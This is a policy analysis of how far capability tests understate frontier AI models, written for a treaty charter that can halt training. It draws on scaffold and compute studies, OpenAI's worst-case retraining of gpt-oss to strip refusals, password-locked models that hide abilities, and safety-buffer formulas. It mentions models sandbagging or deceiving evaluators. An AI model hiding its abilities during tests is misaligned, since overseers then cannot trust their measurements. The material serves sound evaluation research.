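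The famous result therefore reflects Meta's test as much as it reflects GPT-4 Turbo. But Meta had concluded from that test that the models of the time were unlikely to disrupt hacking, and the scaffold later proved useful outside the test. Google developed Naptime into an agent called Big Sleep, which found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The team reported the flaw to SQLite's developers in October 2024 (Google Project Zero, 2024).

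With more recent models, a better scaffold sometimes adds nothing measurable. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested whether METR's plain scaffolds were holding models back. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models, and compared their time horizons with those from its own scaffolds. It resampled the results many times to estimate the uncertainty. Claude Code came out ahead of METR's scaffolds in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex in only 14.5%.

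METR at first suspected that Claude Code had run out of computing budget, but quadrupling the budget barely changed the result. A likelier reason is that people mostly use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, sometimes ended a run by offering further help, even though there was no user to reply. METR's versions of the two scaffolds were also a little rough. A model that OpenAI had trained specifically for Codex might have done better in it, though METR doubts that the time horizon would have more than doubled.

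Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences. The study ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks involving web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the first scaffold, the model repeatedly acted and looked at the result. The second made the model write a plan first, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the first scaffold and 84% in the third. GPT-5.5's scores in its best and worst scaffolds differed by only 4 points on the easier tasks and 6 on the harder ones. Among Anthropic's models, the most capable had the largest gap on the harder tasks, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold.

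The 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 should be discounted somewhat. It excludes attempts spoiled by a software error, and counting those as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The simple loop had no text editor and used a different web browsing tool from the other two scaffolds, so the tools may explain part of the gap. Starace switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money, and a scaffold that forces a model to plan may partly make up for that. The difference between the best and worst of three scores also can never be negative, so chance alone will produce some gap.

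Even so, the result shows that good post-training doesn't guarantee a small scaffold gap. Starace also cites an earlier comparison by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of programming tasks with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot. METR's null result came from comparing scaffolds that were all reasonably good for the tasks. Inspectors can't assume their own scaffold is reasonably good for their tasks until they have tried at least one alternative.

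### More computing time

Testers usually limit a model's computing time by setting a budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Until late 2025 the budget seldom mattered much in hacking tests, because models soon got stuck. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports work with Irregular, another organisation that tests models on hacking, which found that recent models could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less. AISI had too few runs to estimate exact success rates, and it could not say how much of the gain came from the scaffold, which summarised earlier work so that long runs could continue.

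An ordinary criminal could afford these budgets. A run of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that spending per task can rise simply because models now attempt longer tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them. Ten dollars is very little for work that takes an expert many hours, so a score at 50 million tokens is a reasonable estimate of what a small group of attackers could get, and a score at 2 million is probably too low.

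AISI later expressed the effect as a time horizon for hacking tasks, using an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours, and that of one other recent model from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. AISI had previously estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. A sevenfold increase is nearly three doublings, so the larger budget was equivalent to about 13 months of progress at that rate. The larger budget also made the trend among models from the past year about 60% steeper.

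AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59% on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with no sign of levelling off. Newer models made a much larger difference. With the budget fixed at 10 million tokens, they raised the average number of completed steps from 1.7 to 9.8 over the 18 months to February 2026. In a second simulation, of an attack on industrial control equipment, even the most recent models averaged fewer than two of seven steps.

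Outside hacking, the evidence is more mixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with far larger budgets than usual. The table shows the average gain over scores at the largest budget testers typically use. The budgets grew by very different factors, so the last column converts each gain to the gain from a tenfold increase in budget, assuming every doubling adds the same number of points.

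| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
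| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The gain on TerminalBench was small partly because the usual budget was already large and McFadyen and colleagues raised it by little more than a third. The converted figure of 9.2 is very rough for the same reason, but all six models were still improving when the budget ran out. On HealthBench, even 600 times as many tokens added almost nothing. The wide margin of error for FrontierMath is unsurprising, since the researchers used only 12 of its problems.

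McFadyen and colleagues also let models submit answers repeatedly and counted a task as solved if any answer was right. Scores rose by 6 to 17 points on all five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model was told after each try whether it was right, and 9 without that feedback. joelbkr similarly says in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that, on a set of AI research tasks that display a running score, a scaffold could make many short attempts and keep the best. Hackers often get this kind of feedback because they can see whether a break-in worked, but a novice following a model's instructions for a biology experiment may wait weeks for a result.

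The study also re-tests older models with newer methods. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at smaller budgets than their successors, which mostly kept improving as the budget grew. Results from older models may therefore understate how much a larger budget would help a new one. However, splitting a fixed budget into ten independent attempts helped newer models less than older ones, and on FrontierMath it lowered the scores of the three newest.

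Researchers disagree on whether the gains from using more tokens run out. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that performance levels off beyond some number of tokens for models from every period. AISI saw no such plateau on its network attack test. Both findings can be right if performance levels off later for long tasks and strong models, but inspectors would then have to look for the plateau each time.

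### Fine-tuning without the weights

Of the sources of gain, fine-tuning has the thinnest recent evidence. The older figures are large. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text was worth a factor of more than 67 on two difficult mathematics benchmarks and about 5 on two easier ones. Repeating such work on a current frontier model requires its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which developers rarely give to outsiders.

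METR did not have GPT-4's weights for its 2024 study, so it could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's online service, which accepted examples of good answers and probably adjusted only a small part of the model. Someone with the weights could retrain the whole model, or train it to hack by trial and error, rewarding each success. METR gives this limited access as one reason its estimate of further gains may be too low. Another is that OpenAI had presumably trained GPT-4 mostly on commercially useful tasks, so dangerous skills that customers don't pay for may have had more room to improve.

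The studies of scaffolds and computing time leave out fine-tuning. McFadyen and colleagues chose simple, general methods and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. None of these studies measures how far someone who stole a model's weights could raise its scores.

### Why the best-known gains are untypical

Readers are also more likely to hear about large improvements than failed attempts. A team that spends a month on a scaffold and gains two points may never write it up, and later authors quote the most striking published figures. Barnett and Thiergart needed only one case to show what is possible, so the 71% for GPT-4 Turbo was enough. An inspector estimating the typical gap would also need to count GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gained 3 points from the same scaffold on the same tasks.

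A weak starting point also exaggerates gains. Meta's prompt forbade reasoning, and METR put little work into its raw version of GPT-4. Competent inspectors would start from a stronger baseline, so later methods should usually raise their scores by less.

Academic papers tend to err in the opposite direction. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that test language models. The typical paper tested a model that scored 10.45 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best model available at the time. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Many papers did not say when the tests took place, so the audit had to estimate the date. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the gap was 3.52 points. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched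 on.

Gringras and Salahshoor call this distance a "publication elicitation gap", but it mostly compares one model with another, and they did not re-run any tests. Inspectors therefore can't use it to estimate how much higher their own model might score. It is still a reason to distrust a delegate who cites the academic literature to show that AI cannot yet do something.

The audit also illustrates how small shortfalls might compound. If nine separate test conditions each let a model show 90% of its ability, and the losses multiply, only 39% remains. The audit warns that this calculation treats the losses as independent when they interact, and that some of its example figures include the effect of changing models. The computing-time results show one such interaction on FrontierMath, where the newest models gained from a long run and then lost from splitting it into separate tries. Adding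 or multiplying the best gain from each method would therefore overstate the total.

### Which gains can be compared

| Source | Model and tasks | What changed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Toolformer, facts and mathematics | Fine-tuning to use tools | More than 20 times the training compute |
| Davidson and colleagues | Toolformer, translation | Fine-tuning to use tools | About 1 (no gain) |
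| Epoch AI | GPT-4o and o1, science and mathematics | Reasoning training | About 10 times the training compute |
| METR | GPT-4, 195 agent tasks | OpenAI's post-training | 5±2% to 30±6% |
| METR | GPT-4, same tasks | METR's prompts, tools and rating model | 30±6% to 38±6%, not significant |
| Glazunov and Brand | GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows, one attempt | Scaffold | 5% (2% when repeated) to 71% |
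| Glazunov and Brand | GPT-3.5 Turbo, same tasks, one attempt | Scaffold | 1% to 4% |
| Starace | Claude Opus 4.7, harder GAIA tasks | Scaffold and some tools | 56% to 84% |
| Starace | GPT-5.5, harder GAIA tasks | Scaffold and some tools | 6 points |
| METR | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, mainly software tasks | Developer's own scaffold | No significant change in time horizon |
| McFadyen and colleagues | Six models, FrontierMath | 10 times the tokens | 11.7 ± 11.0 points |
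| McFadyen and colleagues | Six models, HealthBench | About 600 times the tokens | 0.3 ± 0.4 points |
| AISI | Best models, hacking tasks | 20 times the tokens | Time horizon from about 2 to 14 hours |
| AISI | Simulated network attack | 10 times the tokens | Up to 59% |

The safest comparisons are between rows that share a model and a set of tasks. METR's two GPT-4 rows share both, and they show that OpenAI's post-training raised the score about three times as much as METR's later work did. The two Naptime rows share tasks and a scaffold but not a model, so they show how much the gain depends on the model. Percentage-point gains on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because a rise from 5% to 15% and one from 85% to 95% may represent very different amounts of progress.

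The first three rows share a unit, but they do not show that tool use matters more than reasoning, because the factors of 20 and 10 come from different benchmarks. METR and AISI both measure time horizons in hours, but they use different tasks and success rates. MIRI roughly estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much compute at the time of use to match performance. At that rate, AISI's twentyfold budget is equivalent to roughly eight times the training compute, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for reasoning training. The rate varies by task, so this comparison is reliable only to an order of magnitude.

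No row converts directly into points on the joint laboratory's 100 tasks, so the inspectors would need to measure gains on those tasks. METR (2026) reviews ways to measure ability and shows why one score at a fixed budget is not enough when results keep improving with spending. It lists the cost of reaching a fixed score as one alternative. For the charter, that would mean estimating how much someone would have to spend to raise the model's score from 58 to 80. A model that could not reach 80 at any budget with the methods tried would have no such cost.

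## How hard testers must try before a failure counts

The joint laboratory's model scored 58, just below the alert threshold of 60. If no method the inspectors try raises the score, the model may have reached the limit of its ability, or the inspectors may have given up too early. A charter needs a rule for when inspectors may stop trying new methods.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind call it naive to conclude that outsiders cannot cause real harm with a model because the developer's own staff could not get it to cause harm in a safe imitation of the real situation. Their reason is that "a bad actor may put in much more effort than we do". When they test a model's safeguards, they compensate by giving the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. They leave open how much effort would be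 enough.

A charter could require inspectors to keep trying until they have tried as hard as the most capable attacker the founders are worried about, until further effort no longer raises the score, or until they have spent a budget that both states agreed in advance. One of OpenAI's experiments shows that these rules can give different answers from the same evidence.

### A worst-case test of an open-weight model

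In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and retrain it. Testing only the released version would therefore have missed much of the risk. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

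The researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while it reasoned. The training data included existing question sets, material prepared with specialists, and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition puzzles and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test. They mainly used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, with the same software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

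Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models were about level. In hacking, the training raised the score on professional puzzles by less than the margin of error, and o3 remained ahead. Every model scored zero on a set of simulated networks unless it received hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

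The comparison with o3 is fairly cautious, since gpt-oss had special training for these tests and o3 did not. The comparison with other open-weight models is less cautious, because they did not have that training either. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison understates what the other models could do in the worst case.

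One biology test, which covers the stages of creating a biological threat, shows why the retraining was necessary. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored higher than the human experts, who scored about 20%.

### Applying the three rules to gpt-oss

OpenAI probably tried harder in most respects than the attacker it had in mind, because a criminal group with a million dollars would not have OpenAI's staff or training software. But the hacking data contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, which a state might well have. The scaffolds were also simple, and Wallace and colleagues investigated them only briefly. Most of the model's failures in hacking came from general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues think this explains why extra hacking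 practice helped so little. They cite studies in which a scaffold that tracks progress and delegates parts of the work improved results, and such a scaffold might have helped with some of these weaknesses.

Testers have a harder time matching an attacker when a model's weights are released openly, because OpenAI cannot withdraw the model and someone may retrain it years later with better methods. The joint laboratory guards its weights, so its inspectors can repeat the test when methods improve.

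One kind of extra effort can stop raising a model's score while another still raises it. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a stronger model and had it choose the best of several possible next steps. Neither method added more than four points in hacking. In biology, having many copies of the model vote on each answer added nothing. But giving the model more attempts at each hacking puzzle, and counting any success, kept raising the score. They fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional puzzles with 367 attempts at each. Testers told to continue until the score stopped rising would have stopped if they had looked only at training methods, but continued if they had looked at repeated attempts.

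A plateau can also be misleading when a test is very hard. On the simulated networks, the model scored zero both before and after the training, but it could have improved a good deal without solving anything. Wide margins of error can hide improvement too. Some of the hacking scores were uncertain by several points, which is enough to hide a gain that would take the joint laboratory's model from 58 to 60.

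If testers get a fixed number of attempts, the result depends on the number the parties choose. The reported hacking scores are based on 12 attempts per puzzle, with which gpt-oss fell well short of the 75% it might reach with 367. Wallace and colleagues think that so many attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced attacker who searches privately for flaws in published code. On a live network, the risk of detection would probably deter the attacker. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since 367 attempts would cost less than $4,000 even at the $10 or so that AISI paid for a long run with newer models. If the parties care about an attacker who has a million dollars and can work undetected, 12 attempts are too few.

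If a treaty sets a fixed testing budget, both states can check whether the inspectors spent it. A requirement to match the best attacker is harder to check because it depends on hacking methods that both states keep secret. If testing must continue until results plateau, a state that wants training to continue may conclude that they have plateaued sooner than a state that wants it to stop. But a fixed budget will go out of date, because newer hacking models have made use of far more computing time than older ones could.

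### Checking the methods on a planted ability

A plateau would be better evidence that a model lacks an ability if the testers knew that their methods usually find abilities that are present. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) reports the kind of stress test that Redwood Research describes, in which a model hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the models in the study imitated a weaker model. The researchers fine-tuned these "password-locked" models without using the password, then compared their scores with those the models got when given the password.

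The main experiments used models with about 7 billion weights and covered programming, mathematics, finding errors in code and multiple-choice questions. Training on good examples usually recovered the hidden ability easily, and for tasks with long answers, a single worked example was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because an answer letter gives a model much less to learn from than a full solution. Training on one group of problems often unlocked the others too, even if they had different passwords.

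Poor examples were much less effective. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, many of them wrong, the tested model's score often levelled off far below its score with the password, and more such examples did not help. Testers who stopped at that plateau would have reported too low a score. In the experiment on finding errors in code, even good examples left the score far below the password score, probably because the model could not imitate them well.

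Sometimes testers have no good examples but can tell whether an answer is right, as in the joint laboratory's search for a hidden password. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this situation by rewarding the locked model for correct answers. This method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in finding errors, provided that the model already gave some good answers. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a very weak model and seldom found a correct solution to reward. Inspectors looking for a skill beyond that of human experts could face both problems, because nobody can write good examples and the model may rarely succeed by chance.

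These experiments probably make recovery look easier than it would be in practice. The locks were simple, and in a small side experiment, models locked from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock. The study did not cover developers who deliberately hide an ability from auditors, which a treaty would have to consider. A model might also hold back during tests. Recovering a hidden skill also doesn't show how much tools or long fine-tuning could add to it.

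Inspectors could still use such experiments to check their own methods. Suppose another team plants a different skill in each of ten copies of the joint laboratory's model, and the inspectors recover all ten. If their true recovery rate is *r*, the chance of recovering all ten is *r*¹⁰, which equals 5% when *r* ≈ 0.74. They can claim with 95% confidence that they find at least 74% of such skills. To claim 90% with the same confidence, they would need 29 successes in a row.

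If we again assume a 50% chance that the model has the dangerous ability, a failed search lowers that chance to about 21% if the recovery rate is 74%, and to about 9% if it is 90%. Both figures assume that natural abilities are as easy to find as planted ones, so the real chances are probably higher.

A charter could combine the three rules. The founders would set a minimum budget based on the attackers they fear, and the inspectors would keep testing past it while any method was still raising the score. They would accept a plateau as evidence only if their methods had recovered planted skills of a similar kind. This would be slower and more expensive than a fixed budget and could not account for a state's secret methods.

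### The European standard and what companies report

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* already sets a written standard for elicitation. It is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.2 calls for methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. Its examples are more computing time, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts. At the least, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. They must also match the setting in which the developer expects people to use it, for instance by giving it equivalent tools.

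The Code therefore follows the attacker-matching rule, but it also has something like a minimum budget. Appendix 3.4 gives 20 business days as an example of a suitable minimum for most risks and test methods, whereas the joint laboratory's testers had one week. The appendix also calls for enough computing power to repeat long runs, and enough engineering help to find software bugs and refusals that lower the score. It does not require testers to continue until the score stops rising.

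For a charter that can halt training, the standard's main weakness is that during training the European Commission lets developers use lighter tests that need not meet Appendix 3. Developers must meet the standard in a full assessment, which they carry out at least before putting a model on the market. If the joint laboratory copied this arrangement, the decision to stop training could depend on its least thorough tests.

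In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on risks from advanced technology, compared what eight developers had reported about elicitation with the requirements of Appendix 3.2. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported any methods. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described extra computing time, scaffolds, tools, prompts revised after failures and, in tests on biological and similar weapons, helpful-only versions of the model. OpenAI gave GPT-5 twelve attempts at hacking tasks. It also mentioned custom training, scaffolds and prompting without specifying which tests used them. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts in hacking tests and described its scaffolds and tools, but the comparison lists no fine-tuning.

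The entries for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba read "Not Mentioned", though these companies may have done unpublished work. Even the fuller entries give little information about effort, since a developer can report "scaffolding" whether it spent an afternoon or three months on it.

### What access inspectors need

Outside inspectors cannot apply most of these methods through the product that ordinary customers use. The table lists what they would need.

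| Access | What inspectors can do with it | What they may miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| A version without refusals | Measure skills that the released model declines to use | The released gpt-oss scored zero on a biology test in which the retrained model beat experts |
| Fine-tuning | Train a copy on the dangerous task | An ability that prompting does not reveal |
| The weights | Retrain the whole model by any method | Gains that a developer's limited fine-tuning service cannot produce |
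| Good examples, or a way to check answers | Give the fine-tuning something to learn from | Much of the hidden ability, as in the experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues |
| Full records of each attempt, including the model's reasoning | Tell a missing skill from a bug, a refusal or a badly managed run | Failures that better testing would fix |

Giving inspectors their own copy of the weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. Inspectors could instead work on the laboratory's machines, where they would choose the training data and order fine-tuning runs. They would need a way to confirm that the laboratory had carried out the runs as ordered.

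Several developers have recently begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company, a practice the industry calls embedded evaluation. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what information such evaluators should have. A month later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to remove some kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture.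 METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four evaluators: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI under "scoped rules of access", studying whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. Apollo may publicly explain the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviours such as deception. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) judged the pilot much more restrictive.

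Apollo and Transluce are mainly examining what models tend to do. To find the most a model can do, inspectors need permission to train it on dangerous tasks and enough computing power to do so. Inspectors who are given a desk and a company laptop do not necessarily get either, so a charter would have to grant both explicitly. It would also have to grant them while the model is still being trained. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some of the worst risks.

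It would also be difficult to keep the inspectors independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that AI companies neither own nor govern the organisations that evaluate them, and that no payment depend on the findings. In the joint laboratory, the two states that own the project would probably also appoint its inspectors.

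Even inspectors with good access may be unable to show anyone else their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. If the joint laboratory worked this way, the delegate who distrusts the score of 58 would have to trust the inspectors without seeing their evidence. Inspectors from both states would need to see the unredacted evidence, including any technique that had raised the model's score.

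## How large a safety buffer should be

The founders of the joint laboratory set the alert threshold 20 points below the danger line without calculating how large the buffer should be. If one state later asks for a buffer of 10 points and the other for 40, neither will have a basis for its number.

A buffer has to cover the usual elicitation gap, uncertainty about that gap, capability growth between tests, and further growth while the laboratory finishes a test, convenes the board and stops the run.

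Doubts about where danger begins are separate from doubts about the tests. Suppose some experts think a model could take over a company network once it can solve 80 of the 100 tasks, and others think 70 would be enough. Cautious founders might then choose 70 as the danger line. Better testing would justify a smaller buffer, but it would not settle the experts' disagreement. If founders combine the two kinds of caution into one number, they can't tell later which part to revise, and they may count the same worry twice.

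### A formula for the buffer

The calculation is easiest on a logarithmic scale of effective compute, where going from 1 unit to 10 is the same distance as going from 10 to 100. Let *r* be the model's growth per month on this scale, *t* the number of months between tests, and *s* the number of months between an alert and the stop.

The worst timing is when a model scores just below the alert threshold. Training continues for *t* months until the next test triggers the alert, and for another *s* months until the laboratory stops training. If the model's capability grows by *r* per month, it has grown by *r*(*t* + *s*) by then. The model was also more capable than its score from the start, by the size of its elicitation gap. The buffer must be at least as large as the growth and the gap together for training to stop before the model crosses the danger line.

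Nobody knows a new model's gap in advance. But if gaps follow a bell curve with mean *g* and standard deviation σ, 95% of them are smaller than *g* + 1.645σ. The buffer *B* that stops the model in time in 95% of cases is therefore:

*B* = *r*(*t* + *s*) + *g* + *z*σ, where *z* = 1.645

For 99% of cases, *z* would be 2.326. The table gives an example with invented numbers. Its last column multiplies factors, which is equivalent to adding distances on a logarithmic scale.

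| Part of the buffer | Assumption | Distance (powers of ten) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, *r*(*t* + *s*) | Effective compute grows tenfold a year; tests every two months; one month to stop | 0.250 | 1.8 |
| Usual gap, *g* | Better elicitation is worth five times the effective compute | 0.699 | 5 |
| Uncertainty, *z*σ | One standard deviation is a factor of two | 0.495 | 3.1 |
| Total, *B* | | 1.444 | 28 |

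The charter would have to raise the alert when the model had about one twenty-eighth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Most of the methods that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a compute-equivalent gain above 5 on at least some benchmarks, so a fivefold gap is not an extreme assumption. Testing monthly instead of every two months would shrink the buffer only to a factor of 23. Halving σ would shrink it to about 16, so in this example a good record of past gaps helps more than extra tests.

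The same formula applies to the joint laboratory if points in the middle of its test behave roughly like steps on a logarithmic scale. Earlier models gained 12 points on average from further elicitation, and one in ten gained 22 or more. If those gains follow a bell curve, σ is about 7.8 points. Covering the gap and its uncertainty then takes 12 + 1.645 × 7.8 points, or about 25, so the founders' 20 points would be too few even if the model stopped improving. If it gains two points a month and the timetable is the same as in the table, growth adds another 6. The buffer should then be about 31 points and the alert threshold 49, so a score of 58 would have stopped training.

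Even this buffer could be too small if some of the formula's assumptions are wrong. Growth may speed up. Between the test and the stop, someone may invent a better scaffold, which would widen the gap. The bell curve may be the wrong shape, since most published gains are modest but a few are enormous. The new model may differ from earlier ones, for instance by hiding its abilities during tests.

The 95% also applies to only one crossing of one danger line. If a charter had ten lines, each with an independent 5% risk, and the model eventually reached them all, the laboratory would have a 40% chance of stopping too late for at least one. However, the formula assumes the worst timing, so the laboratory has more time to stop if the model crosses the alert threshold shortly before a scheduled test.

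### Six times, tested every four

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) aimed for tests that would raise the alert at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach AI Safety Level 3. A model at that level would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic said it would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and promised to pause training before a model reached level 3 unless stronger security was in place.

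Growth between two tests could use up a factor of four, which left a factor of 1.5 for everything else in the formula. Anthropic intended this remainder to let training continue while testers worked. How much time it gives them depends on the stage of training. If a 90-day run uses computing power at a steady rate and is ten times as large as the previous model's run, it matches the previous model's total on day 9. Its own total then grows by a factor of 1.5 in four and a half days. From day 60, the same growth takes 30 days. Because the total grows fastest in percentage terms early in a run, a charter that uses one monthly average for *r* may give its testers too little time.

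A fivefold elicitation gap would be far larger than the remaining factor of 1.5, but Anthropic had tried to deal with much of the gap in other ways. Its definition of level 3 included anything a model could do after post-training that cost less than 1% as much as the original training, using the best elicitation techniques the company knew. It committed to testing models with techniques close to that standard. If the testers did so, the factor of 1.5 had to cover only what they missed and any new methods. Anthropic also planned to repeat the tests every three months, whether or not effective compute had grown, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

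Even on this reading, the margin was thin. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody could put a true upper limit on a model's capabilities. It also expected some tests to take place during training, before fine-tuning was complete, and relied partly on the same buffer to compensate. METR's work on GPT-4 showed that such early tests can badly understate what the finished model will do. Anthropic also proposed to track effective compute by measures such as how well a model predicts unseen text, but a new scaffold can make a model more dangerous without changing that measure.

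The policy suggested that more dangerous models might need a larger buffer or a test at every doubling of effective compute. If the buffer had stayed at a factor of six, testing at every doubling would have left a factor of three for the gap, uncertainty and reaction time.

Anthropic's policy, which it has since rewritten, also covered buffers that turned out to be too wide. If a model triggered an alert but analysis showed that it was more than a factor of six away from danger, the company would write new tests and update the policy, with the board's approval, before training resumed. Six was both the target for the buffer and a limit on how early an alert could come. A charter could adopt a similar rule, but the two states would have to agree on who decides that an alert came too early. At Anthropic, the company that wanted to continue training made that decision itself.

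Eight months later, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* spaced the tests further apart. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It called its danger thresholds "critical capability levels", and it counted abilities that a model would gain from any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding. The company had to be confident that a model would pass its early-warning tests before coming within a factor of six in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of such a level.

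Growth between tests could use up all of that factor of six. Any allowance for the elicitation gap or reaction time would then depend on how the word "confident" is interpreted. Google DeepMind could make the tests easy enough that a model would pass them long before it came within a factor of six, even with poor elicitation. That would in effect create a second, larger buffer, but the framework did not specify its size.

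### Buffers without a number

The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), no longer contains the factor of six and uses "alert thresholds", which the company sets "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. The company can base a threshold on expert judgement as well as test results, and the threshold should give warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new model and again if a later version is substantially more capable, rather than at fixed intervals.

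Nobody outside the company can calculate such a buffer, and the company can move it. Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds if progress speeds up. If a model reaches an alert threshold but the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the company may reset the threshold. That flexibility is reasonable for a company correcting its own mistakes, but under a treaty it would require one state to see an alert and then accept the other's word that it did not matter.

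Under the 2026 framework, the company does not expect outsiders to put in much more effort than its own staff for AI research, unlike for most other dangers. It may therefore judge a model's research ability partly by how much its own work has sped up. This suggests that the gap, *g*, could be smaller for AI research than for hacking or biology, and that a charter should include a separately calculated buffer for each danger line.

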